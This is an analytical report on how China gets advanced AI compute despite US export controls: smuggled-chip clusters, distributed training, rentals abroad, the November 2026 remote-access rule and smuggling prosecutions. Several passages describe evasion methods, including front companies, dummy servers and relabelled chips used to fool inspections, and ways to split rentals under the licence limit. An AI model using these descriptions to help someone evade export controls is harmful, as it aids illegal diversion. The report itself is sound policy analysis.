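Suppose a buyer has 256 identical H100 servers, which hold 2,048 chips. Connecting them at full speed with common 64-port switches takes 96 switches and about 4,100 cables. The servers alone can draw about 2.6 megawatts. At Google's high failure rate, five or six chips would break every day, so the buyer needs a stock of matching spares. In nine months this cluster could do about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 and 4% of the estimate for Grok 4.

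A determined buyer can get the switches and the power. DIGITIMES reports that Chinese clusters have often relied on foreign networking equipment and software even when the chips were domestic, but Huawei now sells its own. Technical support may be harder to replace, because Nvidia does not service smuggled products and the buyer has to depend on independent repairers and its own engineers. That is tolerable for a few dozen servers, but it probably wastes a lot of time in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, where a single network fault can stop a training run.

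Mixing chip generations also wastes computing power. A thousand H100s and a thousand A100s add up to about 1,300 H100-equivalents. But if every chip gets an equal share of the batch, the H100s finish early and wait for the A100s. The whole group then works only as fast as 630 H100s, so the buyer would do better without the A100s. Engineers can recover much of the loss by giving the slower chips less work, but they then have to tune the run for two kinds of hardware. A total in H100-equivalents therefore overstates what a mixed stock of smuggled chips can do in one training run.

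Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in eight-chip servers, which a smuggler can handle much like Hopper servers. It also sells them in the NVL72, a rack in which 72 chips share the fastest links. The rack weighs well over a tonne and draws about 120 kilowatts, around twelve times as much as an H100 server. It also needs liquid cooling, which many data centres lack. Epoch AI puts its price at about $3 million.

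A smuggler can take an NVL72 rack apart, but each of its 18 computing trays holds only four chips, and the buyer needs the matching switches, cables and cooling parts to make the trays work as a rack again. If one shipment goes missing, the rest loses much of its value. Eight-chip servers are safer to buy and still good enough for serious training, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 on them. Large models can therefore still be trained in China, but less efficiently because racks are hard to move.

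### Training across several sites

Developers can manage with slower links if their sites exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The sites average these differences and all make the same update:

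new parameters = old parameters − step size × average difference

In practice the update also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds. If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps, they send a hundredth as much data as they would if they exchanged them every step. Later methods also shrink each message by rounding the numbers to a few bits and sending only the largest changes.

The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the combined model learns less from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of one, though this extrapolates far beyond eight sites.

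The Google team found almost no loss in performance with eight groups of chips. Its 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 with ordinary training. This result may still be compatible with a compute loss of a third, which can be hard to see in benchmark averages.

The team's main advance was to stop the groups from waiting for one another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives less weight to groups that have processed less text. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop broken machines. When the team mixed two generations of Google's own chips, waiting for the slowest group cut useful time to 84%, while the new method kept it at 100% with about the same model quality. The method would suit the owner of a mixed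 lot of chips, but the largest model had 9 billion parameters and the real tests used only thousands of chips.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest training runs done over the internet. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They trained for 20 minutes, exchanged updates for 70 seconds and started again, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In an earlier run, up to 14 groups of eight H100s trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, and the chips were computing 82% of the time.

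The 94.5% figure may be too high for the connections Lidin and colleagues assume, which download at no more than 500 megabits per second. Based on their compression settings, each update should be about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. The 70 seconds makes sense if the limit applied to each chip instead of each participant. If each participant had only 500 megabits per second, the chips would have been computing less than 70% of the time.

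The finished model was trained on about half as much text as Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B, and did about as well on several benchmarks and worse on others. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, reported a distributed run with a 100-billion-parameter model, but the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to the size of a run.

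Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train by the six-operations rule, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI found the same gap between the largest training runs over the internet in 2025 and frontier training. It calculated that the internet runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips.

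That obstacle applies less to China, where the state and a few large companies already control many chips. They could also lay dedicated fibre between sites instead of using the internet. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The test model was the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

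Epoch AI has sketched a much larger version for the United States, with 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre, drawing 10 gigawatts in total. The sites would exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training. The links would need to carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI puts the network's cost at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and expects it to add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI still thinks companies will prefer single sites where they can get the power, because they are simpler to run.

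The chips for a frontier run can be spread across more than one building. But even the smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would have 300 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 Blackwell chips. The design links very large clusters, so it would be of little use to a buyer with a few hundred smuggled servers.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips. Based on Epoch AI's figure for the efficiency loss, they would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a single cluster. A government might accept this inefficiency if it had no other way to train a model, but nobody has shown that the method works at this scale.

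### Work that needs less concentration

Running a finished model is far easier to spread out than training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. A single smuggled server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

Scher and Thiergart base an arms control proposal on this difference. Inspectors would let the chips within a group of, say, 128 keep fast links to one another but would restrict the group's connection to the outside. The group could then send text to users but could not efficiently exchange gradients with other groups.

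Generating synthetic data, which is text generated by one model to train another, is also inference and just as easy to spread across sites. So is much of reinforcement learning. Servers in different places can generate attempts at a task, a program scores them, and a central cluster uses the scores to update the model. The servers can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so slow links do less harm.

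Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used attempts generated by more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. About 80% of the run's compute could therefore be almost anywhere.

If reinforcement learning takes a growing share of frontier training, limiting the size of clusters will hold Chinese developers back less. Scattered chips also help indirectly, because a company that moves its users' requests to smuggled servers can keep its best cluster free for training.

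### Horinger and the scenario of a single Chinese site

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its size from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units to work out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then worked out which chips probably filled the buildings from Huawei's estimated chip sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation, equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

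That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or between 3% and 12% using the range for Horinger. The comparison implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100e. If it has the 1.5 million that Epoch AI has also given for November 2026, the figure for Horinger is closer to 5%. The gap in power is smaller because Huawei's chips do less computing per megawatt. Horinger uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 18% of the 946 megawatts given for Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

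Horinger is still large enough for serious training. At 40% utilisation, 81,000 H100e would need about six months to do as much computing as Grok 4's training took, if Huawei's network and software worked reliably and its customers used the whole site for one run. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* sets out to test that claim.

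The largest AI sites keep growing, which is a problem for China. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while Horinger should reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028. If that pace continues and Horinger grows as expected, it will then have about 3% of the capacity of the largest site. Huawei may build faster elsewhere, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites already match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

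China could also gather the chips it has. In "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, Beijing does this in mid-2026. It brings the country's leading AI companies into one national effort with almost half of China's AI compute, and sends most new chips to a giant data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Half of China's two million H100e is one million, nearly as many as Colossus 2 has on the lower estimate. On paper, pooling would close most of the gap between the two countries' largest sites.

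A pool like that would combine several generations of Nvidia chips with Huawei Ascend chips, which use different software, and every chip would have to be taken from someone who already uses it or hopes to. Local governments have been reluctant to give up even idle chips in remote provinces, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*.

Beijing seems to prefer linking data centres to moving their chips into one place. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* describes a five-year plan under which state telecom companies would connect data centres across the country, with at least 80% of the technology from domestic suppliers. A test network already joins 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Introl sells data-centre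 services and is repeating a claim by the people behind the network, so the figure is weak evidence that China could train a frontier model this way. A months-long training run across several Chinese sites that produced a model matching the American frontier would be much better evidence.

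## Chips inside China and chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can train on a large cluster by renting one abroad. In 2025 the internet company Tencent secured the use of 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). Together, the chips have the processing speed of about 34,500 H100s, over 40% of the estimate for Huawei's whole Horinger site. Tencent could rent the chips without a licence, but buying them would have required one, which BIS would normally have refused.

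Whether the controls keep Chinese training clusters small therefore depends on what chips developers own, how many they can rent, and the rental terms.

### Known rentals and their size

Tencent's contracts for B200 chips in Osaka are worth $1.2 billion, or about $80,000 per chip, according to *The AI Overwatch Act and Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni. The post also says that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their Qwen and Doubao models in Southeast Asian data centres, but gives no chip numbers for either.

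The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly rented about 2,300 chips in Indonesia from a telecom company. News Express' *US House passes bill*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the equipment as 32 GB200 servers. Since 32 times 72 is 2,304, these "servers" are evidently full 72-chip racks, the hardest kind of hardware to smuggle.

The Wall Street Journal described a smaller operation in June 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives. Together the drives held 80 terabytes of data that their employer planned to use to train a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. Carrying the data made sense if the internet connection was slow. At 110 megabits per second the upload would have taken more than two months, while a 10-gigabit line could have done it in less than a day.

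There is less public detail about Singapore and Thailand. In his opening statement at a December 3 hearing, Senator Tim Scott named both, along with Malaysia, as places where Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely, but he did not identify customers or say how many chips were involved (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

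| Customer | Location | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Osaka, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 34,500 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,300 |
| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | About 300 servers | 2,400, if each held eight H100s |

These three rentals total about 42,000 H100e, only 2% of the roughly two million inside China. The true total is surely higher, since reporters found these cases one at a time. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out that when BIS announced new limits in November 2026, it did not say how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

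The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since those limits came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). As a rough guess, that would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or 360,000 H100e, at Tencent's price per chip. Adding those 360,000 to China's two million would reduce a US compute advantage of 10 to 1 to about 8.5 to 1.

The guess could be much too high or much too low. Some of the $12.58 billion may be for capacity that didn't exist yet or for customers outside China, and the contracts may be longer or shorter than Tencent's. The guess also leaves out rentals that continued as before. Still, it suggests that rented compute could be large enough to matter in national comparisons, which usually count chips by location.

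### Reasons to prefer rental

The owner of a rented cluster can lock a customer out within minutes, and the host country's government can order the owner to do so. Nobody outside China can do that to a chip in Shenzhen, so the chip keeps working even if American policy changes. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek, whose 2025 models probably relied in part on Nvidia chips that entered China before the United States tightened its rules in 2023.

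Rental also leaves records. A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can often tell a long training run from a service answering users by the traffic between servers. A government can require the company to keep this information, find out who owns each customer and cap the size of a rental. For chips inside China, American officials depend on the buyer's own reports and on inspections that require Beijing's permission.

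The difference would matter most in a military crisis. The Chinese government could take over any cluster on its territory and use it for intelligence analysis or to run models for the armed forces. It could not count on a cluster in Osaka, because Japan would probably cut the connection. China's army would still have any models that Chinese companies had already trained there, but it could no longer use the Osaka cluster to run them on a large scale.

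### Reasons to treat rental like possession

A model trained in Malaysia is just as capable as the same model trained in Shanghai, and it is easy to move to China. A trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes.

Cutting off a customer therefore stops only future work. The customer can save even an unfinished training run by keeping copies at home. A full backup of a trillion-parameter run, including the extra numbers that training needs, might be 14 terabytes and take about three hours to send. The customer could then continue the run on other chips, if it had enough of them.

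Advance notice weakens the threat further. Governments usually give companies time to comply with a new rule, and the November rule gives data centres 90 days. In that time, 15,000 B200s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed can do about 10²⁶ FLOP. That is nearly three times the computing used to train Llama 3.1 and about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Customer checks are also easy to evade. In the Malaysian case, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese company rented through a locally registered firm with Malaysian directors. A cloud provider that checked only the name on the contract would have found a Malaysian customer, and providers have little reason to look harder at paying customers. A dishonest provider may be worse than a careless one, because its rental business gives it a plausible reason to order thousands of chips that it could then send to China. US authorities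 suspect Megaspeed of doing this.

### What US law allowed before and after November 2026

For most of the period since 2022, US law permitted nearly all of these rentals. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies built their compliance systems on that reading for nearly twenty years.

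There were exceptions for the most dangerous uses and for customers under US sanctions. In May 2025, BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that the chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. A general suspicion of military ties was not enough to require one. Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, could still rent chips in Osaka.

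The Biden administration's unenforced diffusion framework would also have controlled exports of the finished model. Cloud providers were supposed to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training, and to apply for a licence if one was needed, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In November 2026 BIS deleted the export category for model weights (a trained model's parameters), as Morrison Foerster report, so a Chinese company that trains a model abroad does not need a licence under that category to take it to China.

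*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on November 19, sets the current limits. The 2018 law behind the export controls does not explicitly give BIS power over remote access, as Americans for Responsible Innovation had complained, so the rule controls the chips instead. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

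"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance across all the chips, which is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. Tencent's rental is about 45 times the limit, and INF Tech's is about seven times. The Malaysian rental would be about three times the limit if its servers held eight H100s each.

The rule also covers chips that were already abroad. US export regulations count a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chip never moves. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit therefore needs a licence. One that was already serving them above the limit has until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments, so a provider that relied on the old opinions may still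 face legal risk.

A cluster just below the limit is of little use for frontier training. In nine months, 760 H100s could do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1. But a Chinese company could rent 94 eight-chip H200 servers without exceeding the limit, and each server could hold a copy of a trillion-parameter model. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond by training models in China and running them abroad, which is sensible given the limit.

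Renting many small clusters is an obvious way around the limit. The rule counts data centres as one if their operators network them to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The rule is less clear about a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and connects them itself, using training methods that tolerate slow links.

Recommendation systems are another weak point. BIS exempts those run by online shops and social media companies because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. But ByteDance runs some of the world's largest, and the chips that run them can also train language models. To detect this, a data centre's operator would have to notice that the customer had changed the software.

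The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that never left the United States. That would be odd if BIS considered any rental equivalent to possession, but it is easier to defend if the aim is to keep Chinese customers where American authorities can monitor them.

### A Chinese-owned cluster in Malaysia

The distinction is hardest to apply when the owner of an overseas data centre is Chinese. Suppose a Chinese-controlled cloud company bought 1,000 H100s in mid-2023 for a site in Johor, Malaysia. It owns them lawfully because it bought them before the November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. It rents 400 to Chinese developers and the rest to Malaysian companies.

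| What the company does next | Result under US rules |
|---|---|
| Lets Chinese customers copy their trained models home | No breach, unless a prohibited military use is involved |
| Doubles its Chinese rentals to 800 H100s | Needs a licence, because the total passes 12 million |
| Sells some servers to another Chinese-owned company in the same building | Needs a licence, but this is not smuggling because the chips stay in Malaysia |
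| Sells servers to a local trader, knowing that they will go to China | Unlicensed diversion, and smuggling once they arrive |
| Ships servers to Shenzhen or Hong Kong without a licence | Smuggling |

Even the company's starting position may breach the rule after February. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" companies with a Chinese parent, which include the owner. If BIS counts the whole cluster as serving its owner, the total is 15.8 million and the company needs a licence to continue as it is.

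BIS could refuse the licence, fine the company or put it on the trade blacklist, which would cut it off from new chips and spare parts. But it could not switch off the cluster, because everyone with the passwords works for the Chinese owner, who would have little reason to cooperate in a crisis. Malaysia's government could send inspectors, order a shutdown or stop the servers at the port, so American influence over this cluster depends mostly on Malaysia.

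Washington can press for that help. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. But the owner might move the chips first, since 1,000 H100s fill only 125 servers, which would fit into a couple of shipping containers. Datasection can lock Tencent out without moving any hardware, and has a strong reason to if it wants to keep buying from Nvidia. Much of the case for preferring rental therefore depends on who owns the chips as well as where they are.

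### A gap in the restriction or a form of leverage

Until November 2026, US export controls mostly did not cover chips that Chinese customers rented abroad. American officials could in theory have threatened to cut these customers off, but they had no licensing system for large rentals and apparently did not know how many there were. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was still mapping the rentals in August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

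AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that, in the days before the rule came out, some Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected Washington to tighten its limits. The report relies on three unnamed people, but the behaviour is plausible. It suggests that the companies valued rented chips enough for the threat of losing access to matter. It also shows a weakness of such threats, since customers can try to reserve capacity before the limits take effect.

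The new rule could give BIS leverage over Chinese companies that rent chips abroad if it approves some rentals. BIS says it will consider each rental application on its merits, while a Chinese company that wants to buy Blackwells still faces a presumption of denial. A licence could require regular reports and limit the number of chips, and BIS could withdraw it. If BIS instead refuses nearly every application, it will close most of the gap but have almost no licences it could threaten to withdraw. Chinese labs would then need more chips at home for training, which would help Huawei's sales and probably raise the prices smugglers can charge.

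For supporters who mainly want to delay Chinese frontier models, rented chips are as much of a problem as owned ones, and banning sales does little without also limiting large rentals. For those who worry more about what China's armed forces could use in a crisis, chips in Osaka are much safer than chips in Shanghai. Someone with both concerns would want Chinese companies to rent enough chips abroad to serve their users, but not enough in any one place to train a frontier model. The 12 million limit does roughly that, if data centre operators can identify their customers.

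## How restricted chips reach China

Most smuggled chips start out in an ordinary sale. Nvidia sells chips to companies such as Super Micro and Dell, which build them into servers. A customer outside China orders the servers and declares that it will use them itself. In the cases prosecutors and reporters have described, that declaration was false. Diversion occurs when the servers go to a user or place other than the one declared. Resale follows, when someone sells them to users inside China.

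A typical server passes through five sets of hands:

1. A server maker or distributor sells it.
2. A front company in a third country, often in Southeast Asia, buys it and claims to be the user.
3. A freight forwarder takes delivery and ships it on to Hong Kong or mainland China.
4. A broker in China, who has often found the customer in advance, receives it.
5. The user, such as a cloud company or a university, installs it.

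The seller usually deals only with the front company, and the user may deal only with the broker. Some chips skip most of these stages. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a Chinese student who flew home from Singapore with six Nvidia chips in his luggage, for a fee of about $100 per chip. The court cases involve far larger quantities, which travel as ordinary freight.

### The Super Micro case

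On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men in the largest known smuggling case, which involved servers worth about $2.5 billion. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of an American server maker. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Each faced three counts, for conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, and to defraud the government. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Associated Press' *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026) identified it as Super Micro.

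The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

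Super Micro's compliance staff had to approve the sales, so the defendants and Company-1 allegedly gave them false records. Prosecutors say the defendants also prepared for visits by setting out thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, in warehouses where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Super Micro audited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Some of the same dummies later stood in a warehouse for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes.

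The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have put a firm figure on only part of what went to China, which is at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, that is about 1,000 to 1,700 servers, while $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 to 8,300. The thousands of dummies suggest that more than $510 million worth had gone, since dummies were needed only to replace servers that had left the warehouse. But the same dummies could have been used at several inspections, and prosecutors have not published a count of the missing servers.

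Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He admitted four counts, the fourth of which was conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said in March that it was cooperating with the investigation and that the men had broken its policies.

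### Shuwei Shao and the link to Megaspeed

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the original and adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. It alleges that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) lists only Shao, Liaw and Chang as defendants because Sun has already pleaded guilty. The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls the indictment the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed helped smuggle chips.

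Shao is a 52-year-old Chinese citizen who owns several companies. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the Justice Department says one of the companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers, arranged their shipment to China, and used his companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Shao is a fugitive and is probably in China.

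The fullest public account of the new allegations is Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the government's announcement and news agency reports. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

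Prosecutors allege that the company's compliance staff identified a suspicious customer and blocked it, but a senior executive then helped that customer buy under another name.

In July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly texted Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked him to order 256 quickly. Those servers would hold 2,048 chips at eight each, far too few to train a frontier model. The indictment also includes messages from October 2025, in which Liaw sent Shao a New York Times article about Megaspeed and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji.

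Prosecutors say Shao's customers included an unnamed conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. They do not name or accuse Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, but the indictment refers several times to an "Owner-1" who seems to match her description. Megaspeed has said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry.

### Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs

The servers in the indictment are a small part of what Megaspeed bought. It has acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023 for between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). That is about $34,000 per GPU, a plausible price for a data-centre chip and its share of the server. Even if they were all H100s, Megaspeed would have far more computing power than Huawei's Horinger site.

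Megaspeed could lawfully buy these GPUs to rent out in Southeast Asia, and most of them may be there. Nobody has shown publicly how many went to China.

Megaspeed, which Alice Huang founded in 2023, won Nvidia's approval within four days and became its largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or clear ownership had raised no serious concerns during Nvidia's review, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026).

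In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia stopped because, during a series of inspections, Megaspeed's staff did not seem to want Nvidia to look inside some of the boxes. The Super Micro case involved dummy servers, so unopened boxes are weak evidence that chips are in place.

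Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A customer on Nvidia's no-sell list can still try to buy from a server maker or distributor with stock. Internal records that Reuters reviewed include an $804 million order for GB300 systems, Nvidia's newer Blackwell racks, from a supplier linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). The two sums are close, so they may partly cover the same hardware.

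The same records cover about $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total includes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it probably counts some money more than once and is not the value of the chips. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba, appears often, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity through 2028 that look like rentals.

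A GB300 rack with 72 Blackwell chips has turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg traced it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which says it shipped the rack to Malaysia under licence in late 2025 as a sample (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026). How it got from Malaysia to Shanghai is unconfirmed. Shuoyao, the Chinese company that had the rack, describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026).

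### Other prosecutions

| Case | Charges and pleas | Quantity | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | Three charged March 2026 and one added in December; one has pleaded guilty | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | One man and his company pleaded guilty October 2025; two others charged | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | From US warehouses under false labels |
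| ALX Solutions, California | Two charged August 2025 | At least 20 shipments | Singapore and Malaysia |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Four charged November 2025 | 400 A100s allegedly exported, two further shipments stopped | Malaysia and Thailand |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Three charged March 2026 | Chips worth millions of dollars sought | Thailand |
| Singapore | Three charged with fraud February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia |
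| Taiwan | Indictments reported December 2026 | 74 B300 servers allegedly smuggled | Partly through Japan |

The Justice Department announced a smuggling case called Operation Gatekeeper on December 8, 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a Texas company called Hao Global, had pleaded guilty two months earlier to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, with more than $50 million in funding from China. At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips.

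Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who headed the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Gong's group allegedly bought chips through intermediaries who claimed the customers were in the United States or countries such as Thailand. Workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "Sandkyan". Yuan allegedly helped find people to inspect the relabelled chips and told them not to mention China.

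President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China on the same day that prosecutors presented H200 smuggling as a threat to national security. The two positions are compatible, because the government approves the buyer in a licensed sale, while a smuggled chip may go to anyone. But the timing made it harder to explain why the chip itself was dangerous.

**ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor.** Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both then 28, ran ALX Solutions from El Monte, near Los Angeles. Prosecutors say it was founded shortly after the October 2022 export controls and sent at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Payment came from Hong Kong and mainland China rather than from the freight companies, and included $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. These payments helped investigators connect the exports to China, which shipping papers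 can hide by giving a false destination.

In the Florida case, prosecutors allege that four men used a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which never sold any property. They say the group exported 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement stopped two later shipments, one containing ten supercomputers with H100s and the other containing 50 H200s. The 400 A100s equal only about 125 H100s in computing power, so counting prosecutions is a poor way to measure how much computing power reached China.

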